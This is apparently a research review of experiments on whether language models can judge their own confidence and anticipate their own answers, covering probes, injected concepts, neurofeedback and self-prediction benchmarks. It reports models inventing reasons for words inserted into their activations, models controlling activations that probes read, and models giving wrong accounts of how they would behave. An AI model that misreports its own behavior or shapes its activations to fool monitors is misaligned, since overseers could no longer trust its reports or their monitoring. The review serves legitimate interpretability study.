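Information about which answer a model will give is easier to find. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe on model activations to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90 percent accurate. The probe for the right option was less accurate, but it picked the right option more often than the model did. The activations therefore contained information about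 the right answer that the model did not use.

The high accuracy for the model's choice is expected just before the model answers. It would be more surprising to find information about a choice the model will write down only several words later.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one task, a model read the first sentence of a story and continued it by introducing an animal. In another, it explained its reasoning before choosing one of five options. The researchers trained probes, slightly more complex than linear ones, on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four animals or which option the model would eventually name. The probes did better than guessing, which would be 25 percent accurate for the animals and 20 percent for the options.

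Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that models plan their responses. But a story's opening makes some animals more likely than others, and a multiple-choice question usually has one best answer. A probe could pick up these clues even if the model had not yet planned its response. Comparing the probes with a text-only classifier, as in the study of correctness, would help to show how much of their accuracy comes from clues in the prompt. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not tested whether the information the probes detect influences what the model writes next.

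The same study trained probes to predict whether answers would be right. These worked about equally well at almost every layer and needed only about eight internal units, while the probes for animals and options worked best in later layers and needed about 32. This fits the idea that confidence comes from a simple signal that forms before the answer does. But predicting right or wrong involves only two outcomes, which may be why smaller probes were enough, and the questions came from different datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' correctness probe, by contrast, did poorly in early layers and leveled off only around the middle of the model.

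Information about the answer may be more accessible at some points in the response than at others. In the story task, the probes were accurate at the start of the response, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again just before the animal appeared. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model makes an overall plan, works on individual words for a while and then returns to the plan. However, they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the information could still have been present in the middle of the response in a form that these probes could not read.

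They also asked models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens. The estimates from models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Instruction-trained models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. The models thus contained information about the length of their answers that they could not report. The researchers did not run this comparison for the animals or the multiple-choice options, and estimating a number of tokens may be unusually hard.

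### Does a model check what it was about to say?

The best evidence that a model can access information about its output comes from an experiment by Lindsey. He showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

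A model could work this out just by noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore changed the model's earlier activations but left the text the same. To get a list of numbers representing bread, he recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When he added these numbers to the activations for the original sentence, the model more often accepted "bread" as its own choice, and it invented reasons for having thought of the word.

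Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey did not get the same effect when he added a different, random word, or when he added the right word after the reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey concludes that these models check a reply against their earlier activations, which include a prediction of what they were going to say.

Alternatively, the model may work out again which word fits the sentence when it judges whether "bread" was a sensible reply. Because it reads the sentence through the altered activations, it may find that "bread" now fits. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, so the change had not overwritten the text. But a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread.

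Either way, the experiment tests recognition, because the model only has to judge a word it can see. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, no activations remain from the model's first answer, so even a model that was good at consulting its earlier activations would have to work out its answer again.

### Can a model control its activations?

Lindsey also tested a simpler kind of control than output modulation. He asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched those for that word.

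In every model he tested, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word. Offering a reward for doing so had a similar effect. When told not to think about the word, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In recent models such as Opus 4.1, the word faded to the normal level by the final layer, so it had little chance to affect the output.

Lindsey does not claim that this requires introspection. Mentioning a word is enough to make a model represent it to some extent, and the instruction could make the model pay more or less attention to it. Unlike the Second Chance Game, the experiment also names the word the model must control.

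In neurofeedback, a person tries to raise a score based on their own brain activity without knowing what the score measures. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2025. They showed models example sentences with labels derived from a probe, such as one that distinguishes morally good from bad sentences, then asked the models to imitate one of the labels. The probe's output changed in the requested direction, and the researchers concluded that models can control their activations.

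Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without any such control. It could infer from the examples that one label goes with kindness and write a kind sentence, and its activations would change simply because it was writing that sentence. Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence in some of their experiments, but the model could still have been preparing to write a kind one.

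In their own version, Aoki and colleagues told the model to output the same sentence every time and gave it a score from 0 to 100 after each reply. Each session lasted 50 turns. Without telling the model, they based the score on a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. The score rewarded higher probe outputs in one condition and lower ones in another, and it was random in a third. They tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families with about 250 sentences from each of three datasets. They measured both the probe's output and the model's own judgment of the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative.

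Rewarding a higher probe output produced significantly higher outputs than rewarding a lower one in 45 of 120 tests. More than half of these came from the sentiment dataset. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation. On the sentiment sentences, the probe output at the middle layer tended to rise in all three conditions, even when the scores were random.

This drift also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the positive results. If activations become more positive in every condition, scores rise when the reward is for positive sentiment and fall when it is for negative sentiment. Rising scores are also good news, which might make the activations more positive.

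As Aoki and colleagues acknowledge, failing the neurofeedback test does not show that a model lacks control. To pass, the model has to discover what the score measures and then change the score without changing a word. In the Second Chance Game, the goal is clear and the model is free to change its answer, so poor neurofeedback results are weak evidence of how well it could do in that game.

### Training models to report their internal states

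Models might fail to report their activations because they have never had feedback on such reports. Geiping (2026) supplied that feedback in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Proprioception is the sense of where one's body is, and Geiping uses the word for reports about internal states that a researcher can check.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many specialized parts, called experts. One of the models in the study, Qwen3.6-35B, has 256 experts in each layer. Geiping trained models to say which expert had ranked highest for a given word in the conversation. He also trained them to report the probabilities and entropy of their next-token predictions at that point, and which token they would have put there instead of the one that followed.

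The models learned most of these tasks. They easily learned to name experts and alternative tokens, but apparently could not learn to report how much weight the leading expert had received. When some of their internal states changed during training, their reports mostly matched the new states, much as in Binder and colleagues' experiment on changed behavior.

An outsider could guess some of these states, because a model may often send the same word to the same expert. To discourage models from relying on this, Geiping gave less weight to training examples that could be answered correctly from a simple table of each word's usual answer. The models' access to their states also seemed imprecise. When two experts were so close that rounding differences determined which ranked first, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which was first.

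Entropy is closely related to confidence, and naming an alternative token is close to what the Second Chance Game requires. Models can therefore be trained to report both kinds of information, but this doesn't show that they can report either without training. The questions were also about tokens already in the conversation, so the models were reporting on an earlier prediction instead of anticipating an answer.

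### Noticing a change without identifying it

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the insertion from its own words. In 100 trials with no insertion, the production models never claimed to detect one.

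Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether noticing an insertion and identifying it depend on the same mechanism. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6 to 53.9 percent of insertions and correctly identified 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Llama detected 4.3 to 31.7 percent and correctly identified 0.7 to 12.9 percent. These figures exclude incoherent replies, which were common when the insertion was strong.

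The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the inserted concept. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying what it is.

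They then tried to affect identification without affecting detection. In one test, they placed the concept word in the model's earlier reply. This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped altering the activations before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the concept had been inserted in the middle or later layers. This suggests that models often name the right concept because the altered activations push them toward saying it.

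The timing of the guesses supports this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one of the layers tested. Qwen may have said "apple" by default unless the inserted concept had enough influence to displace it.

It is less certain that the models were detecting a change in themselves. At many layers, they claimed that another model had received a thought as often as they claimed that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for settings where the models rarely made this claim about another model. Even in one of these settings, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes can't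 explain the whole effect, but it could explain much of it.

The models may also have detected more than they reported. Even when they denied an inserted thought, the insertion often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in their middle layers. Later layers suppressed this difference before it could affect the reply.

### How far this resembles knowing that one knows

A model that notices an insertion without identifying it has a general signal without the content that caused it. This makes it plausible that a model could similarly know how sure it is without knowing its answer. But noticing an unusual change is different from judging confidence. Questions that a model can't answer are ordinary, and the experiments do not show that the same signal distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to insertions.

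Failing to identify an inserted concept is also different from failing to anticipate one's output. Qwen could not identify a concept that a researcher had inserted, but nobody asked it to predict its own reply. It might have correctly predicted that it would say "apple" while knowing nothing about the insertion.

Identification is also harder than detection, because the model has to choose from thousands of words instead of answering yes or no. A weak signal might be enough for detection but not identification, even if both used the same mechanism. The unrelated guesses count against this explanation but don't rule it out, since a model with too little information might fall back on a default word.

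In the experiment with the filled-in replies, by contrast, the content of the inserted concept mattered. Claude accepted "bread" as its own word when its earlier activations had been altered to represent bread, but not when they had been altered to represent a random word. In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when the concept was inserted slightly past the middle of the model. The model was best at detecting inserted thoughts about two thirds of the way through, but inserting the concept at that layer had no effect on whether it accepted the filled-in word. Lindsey suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms for monitoring themselves, each suited to a different task.

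## Do the two abilities come apart in the same models?

Some models are much better at one ability than the other, but the tests differ so much that this is only weak evidence for two separate skills. The most direct comparisons come from Ackerman's two games and from two sets of tests in which models predict several things about their own answers.

### The two games, model by model

Ackerman bases his claim of a separate skill on which models succeeded in each game. He does not report the correlation between models' scores in the two games, so the comparison depends on individual models. The table covers seven of them. The middle column, from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows whether a model's choices in the Delegate Game tracked its baseline results on all four question sets, after controlling for some surface features. The last column gives the later paper's results for the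 Second Chance Game.

| Model | Delegated well on all four sets | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Passed every test on both sets |
| Grok 3 | Yes | Entropy rose on both sets |
| DeepSeek Chat | Yes | No significant rise in changes on GPQA; did not favor second choice on SimpleQA |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Not in the strict tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | Not in the strict tests |
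| GPT-4.1 | No | Passed every test on both sets |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | No significant rise in changes on GPQA; entropy rose on SimpleQA |

GPT-4o did well in both games. DeepSeek Chat is the best example of confidence assessment without output anticipation, although it changed significantly more of its answers on the SimpleQA questions. GPT-4.1 shows the reverse pattern, and the interim report calls it "curiously deficient" at assessing its confidence.

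GPT-4.1 may have more access to its confidence than its results suggest. The score in the middle column depends on whether the model's baseline answers were right, and GPT-4.1's confidence was a poor guide to that. GPT-4.1 was also too reluctant to delegate, which limits how high its score can go. Suppose a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates a tenth of all the questions, choosing only ones it would get wrong. The correlation between its decisions and its baseline results would be only 0.33, even though every delegation was correct.

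Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the Delegate Game whose team did better than either player would have done alone. It seems to have done less well in the Second Chance Game. According to the interim report, when it retried GPQA questions it had got wrong, it was not significantly more accurate than chance, so it may have been guessing, at least on that set. This could be a clearer case than DeepSeek Chat of a model having one ability without the other, but Ackerman did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later tests that might have settled this.

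### Is anticipation really rarer?

The strict tests in the Second Chance Game require token probabilities, which Anthropic does not provide for its Claude models. Those tests cover 12 models, including only one of the study's five Claude models, Claude 3 Haiku. Ackerman estimated its probabilities by asking it each question repeatedly. GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also missing from the strict tests.

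The missing Claude models matter because *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that the Claude family did especially well in the Delegate Game. If these models also anticipate their answers, that ability is more common than it looks, and if they don't, the case that the two abilities are separate is much stronger than it is now.

The number of models that seem to have the ability also depends on which tests they must pass. Eight of the 12 models changed significantly more answers on both question sets. Six of those eight also favored their second choice on both sets, but only three also met the requirement that entropy not rise. Half of the 12 models would therefore pass without the entropy test. A model can fail that test even if it anticipates its answer perfectly, as in the earlier example of ruling out a nearly certain answer.

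Success in the Delegate Game was also inconsistent, since few models had a significant result on all four question sets. The Delegate Game has no series of tests comparable to the Second Chance Game's, so success in the Second Chance Game is rarer partly because the standard is stricter.

### What Grok 3 would have answered

Grok 3's remarks in the Delegate Game about what it would have answered seem to show anticipation without modulation. When asked at baseline for the release date of an update to the video game Terraria, it answered May 16, 2011. In the game, it delegated the question but wrote that it would have given the same date. For another question, it named the same sports team as before, Fenerbahçe Grundig.

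The remarks did not always match the baseline answers. When asked about an architect, Grok 3 named Francisco Tamburini at baseline but said in the game that it would have named Carlos Thays. Its baseline probability for Tamburini was only 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the Terraria date and 0.62 for the team. Ackerman found more generally that remarks matched more often when the baseline answer had been more probable. On the short-answer science questions, which call for much longer responses, the remarks often had the same gist as the baseline answers but not the same wording.

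In the Second Chance Game, however, Grok 3 did not raise its change rate on either set of short-answer questions. If the remarks show that it anticipated its output, it must have failed because it could not use that information.

A simpler possible explanation is that the remarks are just ordinary answers to the questions. A model that tends to give the same answer whenever it considers the same question will match its baseline in these remarks, and will repeat its baseline answer in the Second Chance Game unless something leads it to a different one. Stable answers would then explain both results without any anticipation. The link with probability supports this explanation, since more probable answers are also more stable.

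Grok 3 could also change its answers. It did so significantly more often on both multiple-choice sets, though with higher entropy. Multiple-choice questions list the other options, whereas on a short-answer question the model has to come up with an alternative itself.

A modified Second Chance Game could help separate these explanations. The model would first write down the answer it thinks it gave, then give a different one. If Grok 3 wrote its baseline answer and then avoided it, its trouble in the original game would be in using an answer it had not written. If it wrote its baseline answer and then repeated it, the trouble would be in modulation.

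The remarks also reveal little about Grok 3's confidence in its own answers. In the examples from the factual questions, its teammate had got only five of 50 questions right. Grok 3's remarks expressed low confidence in the teammate, but it delegated anyway, "as a test". It delegated too often in general, so its decision to delegate any one question is poor evidence that it was unsure of the answer.

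### Associations, refusals and difficulty

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) gave 15 models three tests of whether they could predict their own behavior. Two of the tests concern output anticipation and the third is closer to confidence assessment, but the results don't necessarily show which ability is stronger.

In the association test, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it received another list of words related to the target and had to identify the ones it had listed. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, classifying 63 percent of the words correctly. Models tended to select too many words, perhaps because they judged whether each word was related to the target instead of whether they would have listed it.

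In the refusal test, models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some not. They then responded to each request and, in another session, judged whether their response had answered it. Again o4-mini did best, with a score of about 89 percent, inferred from its 73 percent average over the three tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32 percent. Nearly all the models wrongly predicted a refusal more often than they wrongly predicted an answer. They may have predicted refusals from how dangerous a request sounded.

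In the difficulty test, models received four exam questions at a time, along with the correct answers, and ranked them from easiest to hardest for themselves. The benchmark counts questions a model got right as easier than those it got wrong. If the model got both right or both wrong, the question that took fewer tokens counts as easier. Large models put about 70 percent of pairs in the right order, and small models about 60 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 73 percent and o4-mini scored 67 percent.

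These percentages are not comparable, because the association score is a share of words, the refusal score a share of requests and the difficulty score a share of pairs. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* gives chance as 50 percent for all three, which is what random guessing would score, but giving the same answer every time can score higher. Most of the words in the association test had not been in the models' lists, so a model that answered no for every word would score above 50 percent. If 35 percent of the words had been in its list, it would score 65 percent, more than the best model did. Likewise, a model that answers 80 percent of requests could score 80 percent on refusals by always predicting that it will answer. Giving the same answer every time has no such advantage in the difficulty test.

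The difficulty test also measures confidence less than its name suggests, because most of the score depends on predicting the length of an answer, which is a property of the output. When a model gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong, token counts decide which is harder. The models with reasoning capabilities answered 88.2 percent of the exam questions correctly, so this would happen for about 79 percent of randomly chosen pairs. For the models without reasoning, which answered 80.1 percent correctly, the share is about 68 percent. The reliance on length may be why the reasoning models ranked questions by difficulty no better than the others (68.3 percent against 68.7), despite answering more of them correctly.

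Across the models, scores on the three tests were barely correlated, and the benchmark paper concludes that each test measures a different capability. This is weak evidence for a separation because, with only 15 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. The benchmark also counts replies in the wrong format as errors, which adds variation unrelated to self-knowledge.

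The same study asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. One Llama model wrote a question asking for the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin. It then answered correctly, as nearly all the models did with their own questions. The task is nearly impossible because a model that can give the correct answer when writing a question can usually give it again. None of the responses mentioned this difficulty, and the reasons they gave for expecting a wrong answer were mostly general facts about what is hard to remember.

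### Predicting one's answers and one's accuracy

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine tasks to make such scores easier to compare, using questions about math, programming, safety and social bias. It defines self-modeling more broadly than Ackerman does, as a model's ability to answer questions about its own behavior, including how often it is right.

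Three of the tasks bear most directly on the two abilities:

- In output prediction, the model predicts its full response to a prompt, and the score is how similar the prediction is to the real response.
- In feature rate, the model estimates how often its responses to a prompt would have some feature, such as exceeding 200 words.
- In self-accuracy, the model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly.

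A raw score can be misleading when a model nearly always behaves the same way. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a skill score by subtracting the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall behavior. For estimates such as feature rate and self-accuracy, this predictor always gives the model's average. A skill score of zero means that the model did no better than the predictor. Averaged over all nine tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a skill score of 0.147 out of a possible 1.

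The table gives the skill of three open models before any special training.

| Model | Output prediction | Feature rate | Self-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | −0.116 | −0.048 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.489 | 0.050 | −0.028 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.341 | −0.103 | 0.012 |

The models score much higher at predicting their outputs than at predicting their accuracy, the opposite of what Ackerman suggests, but this comparison may overstate their skill at output prediction. The simple predictor scores zero on that task, so any resemblance between the predicted and real responses counts as skill. A model can also do well by just answering the prompt again, as in the simplest form of the hypothetical-question method.

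The maximum possible skill also differs. It is 1 for output prediction but only 0.25 for feature rate and self-accuracy. For the latter two, an estimate scores 1 − (r − g)², where r is the model's estimate and g is the true rate. The simple predictor loses only the variance of the true rates, which can never exceed 0.25, so no model can beat it by more than that. If a model gets 90 percent of questions right, with one attempt at each, its self-accuracy skill can be at most 0.09.

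Feature rate is a better comparison for self-accuracy because the two use the same formula and the same kind of simple predictor. On these measures, Qwen was better at predicting features of its output, while Llama and GPT-OSS were better at predicting their accuracy. Most of the scores are below zero, so the models would have done better by always giving their average.

However, a model can have information about itself and still get a negative score. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which is 95 percent confident in its right answers and 90 percent confident in its wrong ones, is right half the time. Its skill would be about −0.16, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Ackerman's correlations would reflect this separation. Zeng and colleagues also treat unreadable replies as the worst possible estimates, which lowers the scores further.

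A bigger problem with self-accuracy as a measure of confidence is that, on the math and social-bias questions, the model is shown the correct answer and asked how likely it is to give that answer. A model that can anticipate its output only has to check whether that output matches the answer shown. One question is about a straight man who spends a long time trying on clothes while a gay man stands and watches, and the model has to say who was not interested in fashion. In all five attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 replied that there was not enough information. When it was shown that the official answer was the gay man, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might say there was not enough information, but it gave that possibility too little weight and put its chance of giving the official answer at 60 percent.

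Zeng and colleagues also hid the correct answer from six leading models. The models' average score fell only from 0.789 to 0.759, so they may have made little use of the answer when they could see it. However, these are raw scores, without the simple predictor's score subtracted.

In another task, a model predicts the confidence it reported when it answered a question. This combines the two abilities because the reported confidence is itself an output. All three open models did worse than the simple predictor, with skills of −0.261 for Llama, −0.081 for Qwen and −0.222 for GPT-OSS.

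### A note that changes the answer

Leading models can also mispredict their answers to easy questions. Zeng and colleagues took a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times as much. The correct answer, their combined weight, is 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound less than the correct figure.

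GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Yet when shown both versions of the problem and asked whether their answers would differ, both models answered no, with the explanation that they would ignore the note and calculate Alex's weight from the relationship given.

The models had no trouble with the arithmetic and recognized that the note was inconsistent, but they mispredicted which of two possible answers they would choose. They predicted that they would do what a careful solver would do, when in fact they usually treated the note as a correction.

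Claude Opus 4.7 also predicted that its answer would stay the same, and it was right: the answer changed in only three of ten attempts. But it gave much the same explanation as the other two models. All three predictions could have come from a general belief about how to solve the problem, and that belief happened to fit Claude's behavior. Zeng and colleagues chose this problem as an illustration, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen.

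Claude made a similar mistake about a programming task. It predicted a 92 percent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, because that was the usual approach, but only one of its five programs used them.

### Does training one ability improve the other?

If the two abilities depend on the same information, training a model on one might improve the other. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the three open models for accurately predicting their own behavior. The training questions came from about 100 datasets, none of which were in the benchmark. The table shows how much each model's skill changed after training on a single task.

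| Model | Trained on | Change in output prediction | Change in feature rate | Change in self-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Output prediction | +0.069 | +0.130 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Feature rate | +0.052 | +0.077 | +0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-accuracy | +0.017 | +0.094 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B | Output prediction | −0.159 | +0.027 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | Feature rate | −0.055 | +0.026 | +0.031 |
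| Qwen3-8B | Self-accuracy | −0.017 | −0.011 | +0.022 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Output prediction | +0.062 | +0.134 | −0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Feature rate | +0.187 | +0.066 | −0.098 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Self-accuracy | +0.105 | +0.086 | −0.041 |

Llama improved on all three tasks whichever one it trained on, but this may not show a shared ability. It improved more on feature rate after training on either of the other tasks than after training on feature rate itself, which suggests that it learned something general, such as how to reply in the required format.

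Zeng and colleagues confirm that the format of replies affects scores. Their reward included a bonus for readable replies, and before training, GPT-OSS often used up its space on reasoning and gave no answer. When the models trained on all the tasks together, better predictions accounted for only 38 percent of the improvement in GPT-OSS's raw scores and 45 percent in Llama's, and more readable replies accounted for the rest.

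For Qwen, better predictions accounted for 88 percent of the improvement, so its results are easier to interpret. Training on either output task raised its self-accuracy by about 0.03, slightly more than training on self-accuracy did. Training on self-accuracy did not improve either output task. These changes are small enough to be noise, but they could mean that learning about its outputs helps a model judge its accuracy and not the other way around. That would make sense, because the prompt often shows the correct answer.

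GPT-OSS became worse at self-accuracy after training on any of the three tasks, including self-accuracy itself. Even direct training produced no improvement in confidence assessment that could carry over to other tasks, so its results provide little evidence about transfer.

Two other kinds of training more nearly separate how sure a model is from what it would say. In one, the model estimated the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers, which measures its confidence without identifying the answers. In the other, it named its second most likely answer, which gives part of the content but not how sure it is. Self-accuracy was higher after training on the gap than on the second answer in all three models, by 0.052 for Llama, 0.020 for Qwen and 0.023 for GPT-OSS. Neither kind of training was consistently better for output prediction or feature rate.

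One would expect this if confidence were partly separate from the content of the answer. But the differences are small, and even if neither kind of training had an advantage, the same kind would do better in all three models a quarter of the time.

### Can another model predict just as well?

A model can predict its own behavior from general knowledge about language models, so the two abilities could look alike or different for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues checked this by taking models trained to estimate how often a change to a prompt would change the answer, and having them predict each other's behavior.

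Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Qwen had a skill of 0.129 on its own behavior, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS had a skill of 0.125 on its own behavior, compared with 0.085 for Qwen predicting GPT-OSS. Between Qwen and Llama, however, the stronger model had the advantage, and Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on general capability as on whether a model is predicting itself.

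This differs from Binder and colleagues' finding that a weaker model could predict its own behavior better than a stronger model could predict it. The tasks also differ. Binder and colleagues asked about properties of short answers, while many of these questions are about how a model reacts to a change in wording. Zeng and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with models trained to predict their outputs or their accuracy. Models may therefore still have private information about one of these and not the other.

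## What would a dissociation between them show?

A model might be able to judge how sure it is but not anticipate its answer simply because anticipating an answer is harder, so this result would not show that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Tests of equal difficulty would give better evidence, as would an experiment that disturbs each ability in the same model without affecting the other.

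### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is success at one task with failure at another. The idea comes from neuropsychology, which uses the effects of brain injuries to work out how the healthy mind is organized. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), Davies credits its logic to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who set it out in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, on the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if touch still works normally, this doesn't show that the area is specifically for vision, because sight might only be more vulnerable to the damage. He also wanted to see damage elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight, and he called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

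Two patients, HM and KF, show how evidence of a dissociation can change a theory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory: after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice at first called this "theoretically impossible". KF's case favored theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

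DeepSeek Chat, which delegated well but showed no clear sign of anticipating its answers, would correspond to one of these patients, and GPT-4.1, which showed roughly the opposite pattern, to the other.

### When one task is just harder

Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. The same objection applies to Ackerman's games. A model deciding whether to delegate chooses between two actions, while a model anticipating its answer has to pick one of four options or one of countless possible phrases. If difficulty were the whole explanation, we would expect some models to be able to assess their confidence but not anticipate their output.

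Difficulty can even produce an apparent double dissociation. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two imaginary patients who have lost 25 and 70 percent of the same mental resource. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on the other hardly changes until about 30 percent of the resource is gone, then drops steeply. The mildly injured patient therefore does better on the second task and the severely injured patient does better on the first, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have left.

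In this example, the mildly injured patient outperforms the other on both tasks. Davies, following Shallice, therefore requires a crossover, in which each patient does better than the other on one task. For two language models, this means that one must be better at assessing its confidence and the other at anticipating its answers. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single process can cause such a crossover if more of the process never lowers either score, because each model would need to have more of the process than the other.

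That condition may not hold for language models. Suppose post-training makes a model more decisive. Its answers become more stable and therefore easier to anticipate, but it also becomes surer of its wrong answers and delegates badly. Decisiveness alone could then make two models' results cross. Kadlec and van Rooij describe a stronger pattern, the reversed association, in which the two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. They credit it to Dunn and Kirsner and consider it sufficient to infer at least two processes. Decisiveness alone would not produce this pattern, since it would always push the scores in opposite directions.

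Two processes need not mean two separate mechanisms. Both tasks may use the same two components but rely more on different ones, so that damage to either component mainly affects one task. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but it would make little sense to say separate systems handle the two places. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues from the effects of damaging a simple electrical system that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules. Davies accepts that a double dissociation can't prove a theory, but thinks it can make one theory a better explanation than its rivals.

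Neuropsychologists also rely on assumptions that language models don't satisfy. They assume that all healthy minds have the same basic organization, and that an injury can remove parts of it but not add new ones. These assumptions let them use patients HM and KF in a single argument about human memory. Models from different companies have no such common starting point, and training can add mechanisms. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Chat may differ because of how their developers trained them, and such a difference would reveal little about how either model is organized. Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training, or altering one model's activations, would be more informative.

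### Four possible explanations

If models really are better at assessing their confidence than at anticipating their answers, one explanation is that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. The best evidence for this is that models seem to recognize familiar names separately from retrieving facts about them. If the mechanisms are separate, researchers should be able to impair either ability without affecting the other, and training one should do little to improve the other.

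Ackerman offers a speculation about the hippocampus, which supports both factual recall and self-simulation, to explain why models anticipate their answers poorly and why they judge their confidence no better on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Ackerman thinks people have a clearer sense of which facts they know. If the hippocampus matters in this way, people with damage to it should do worse than others in the Second Chance Game, even when neither group remembers its earlier answers.

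However, three OpenAI models passed all of Ackerman's tests without a hippocampus, so the lack of one can't explain their results. A language model can also process the same question again with the same parameters, which gives it a way to reproduce its answer that people don't have.

Another explanation is that both abilities use one internal signal, such as an early version of the four options' probabilities, and that confidence, a single number, is easier to extract from it than a specific answer. Distinguishing sure from unsure takes one bit of information, while picking one of four letters takes two and picking one of 10,000 words takes about 13. If the rest of the model receives only a noisy copy of the signal, that copy might still indicate that a question is hard but not which answer the model would give.

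If this explanation is right, some models will assess their confidence well and anticipate their answers badly, but none will do the reverse. Anticipation will also be easier when there are fewer possible answers. The evidence so far doesn't fit either prediction well. GPT-4.1 seems to show the reverse pattern, though its reluctance to delegate may hide how well it assesses its confidence. Success in the Second Chance Game did not differ significantly between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. But short answers have many more alternatives, so a model can more easily avoid one by chance, and this could hide a difference.

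Models may instead anticipate their answers well but have too little control over what they say. Grok 3's remarks about what it would have answered fit this explanation, as do the small models in Gumaan's experiments that repeated failed moves they could see. If the explanation is right, a model should name its coming answer accurately and still give it when told to avoid it. The surer the model is, the better it should be at naming the answer and the worse at avoiding it. Ackerman found that models were least likely to change the answers they were most certain of, which fits this prediction. But weak control can't explain poor results on tests that require no avoidance, such as those where models without special training try to predict their own answers.

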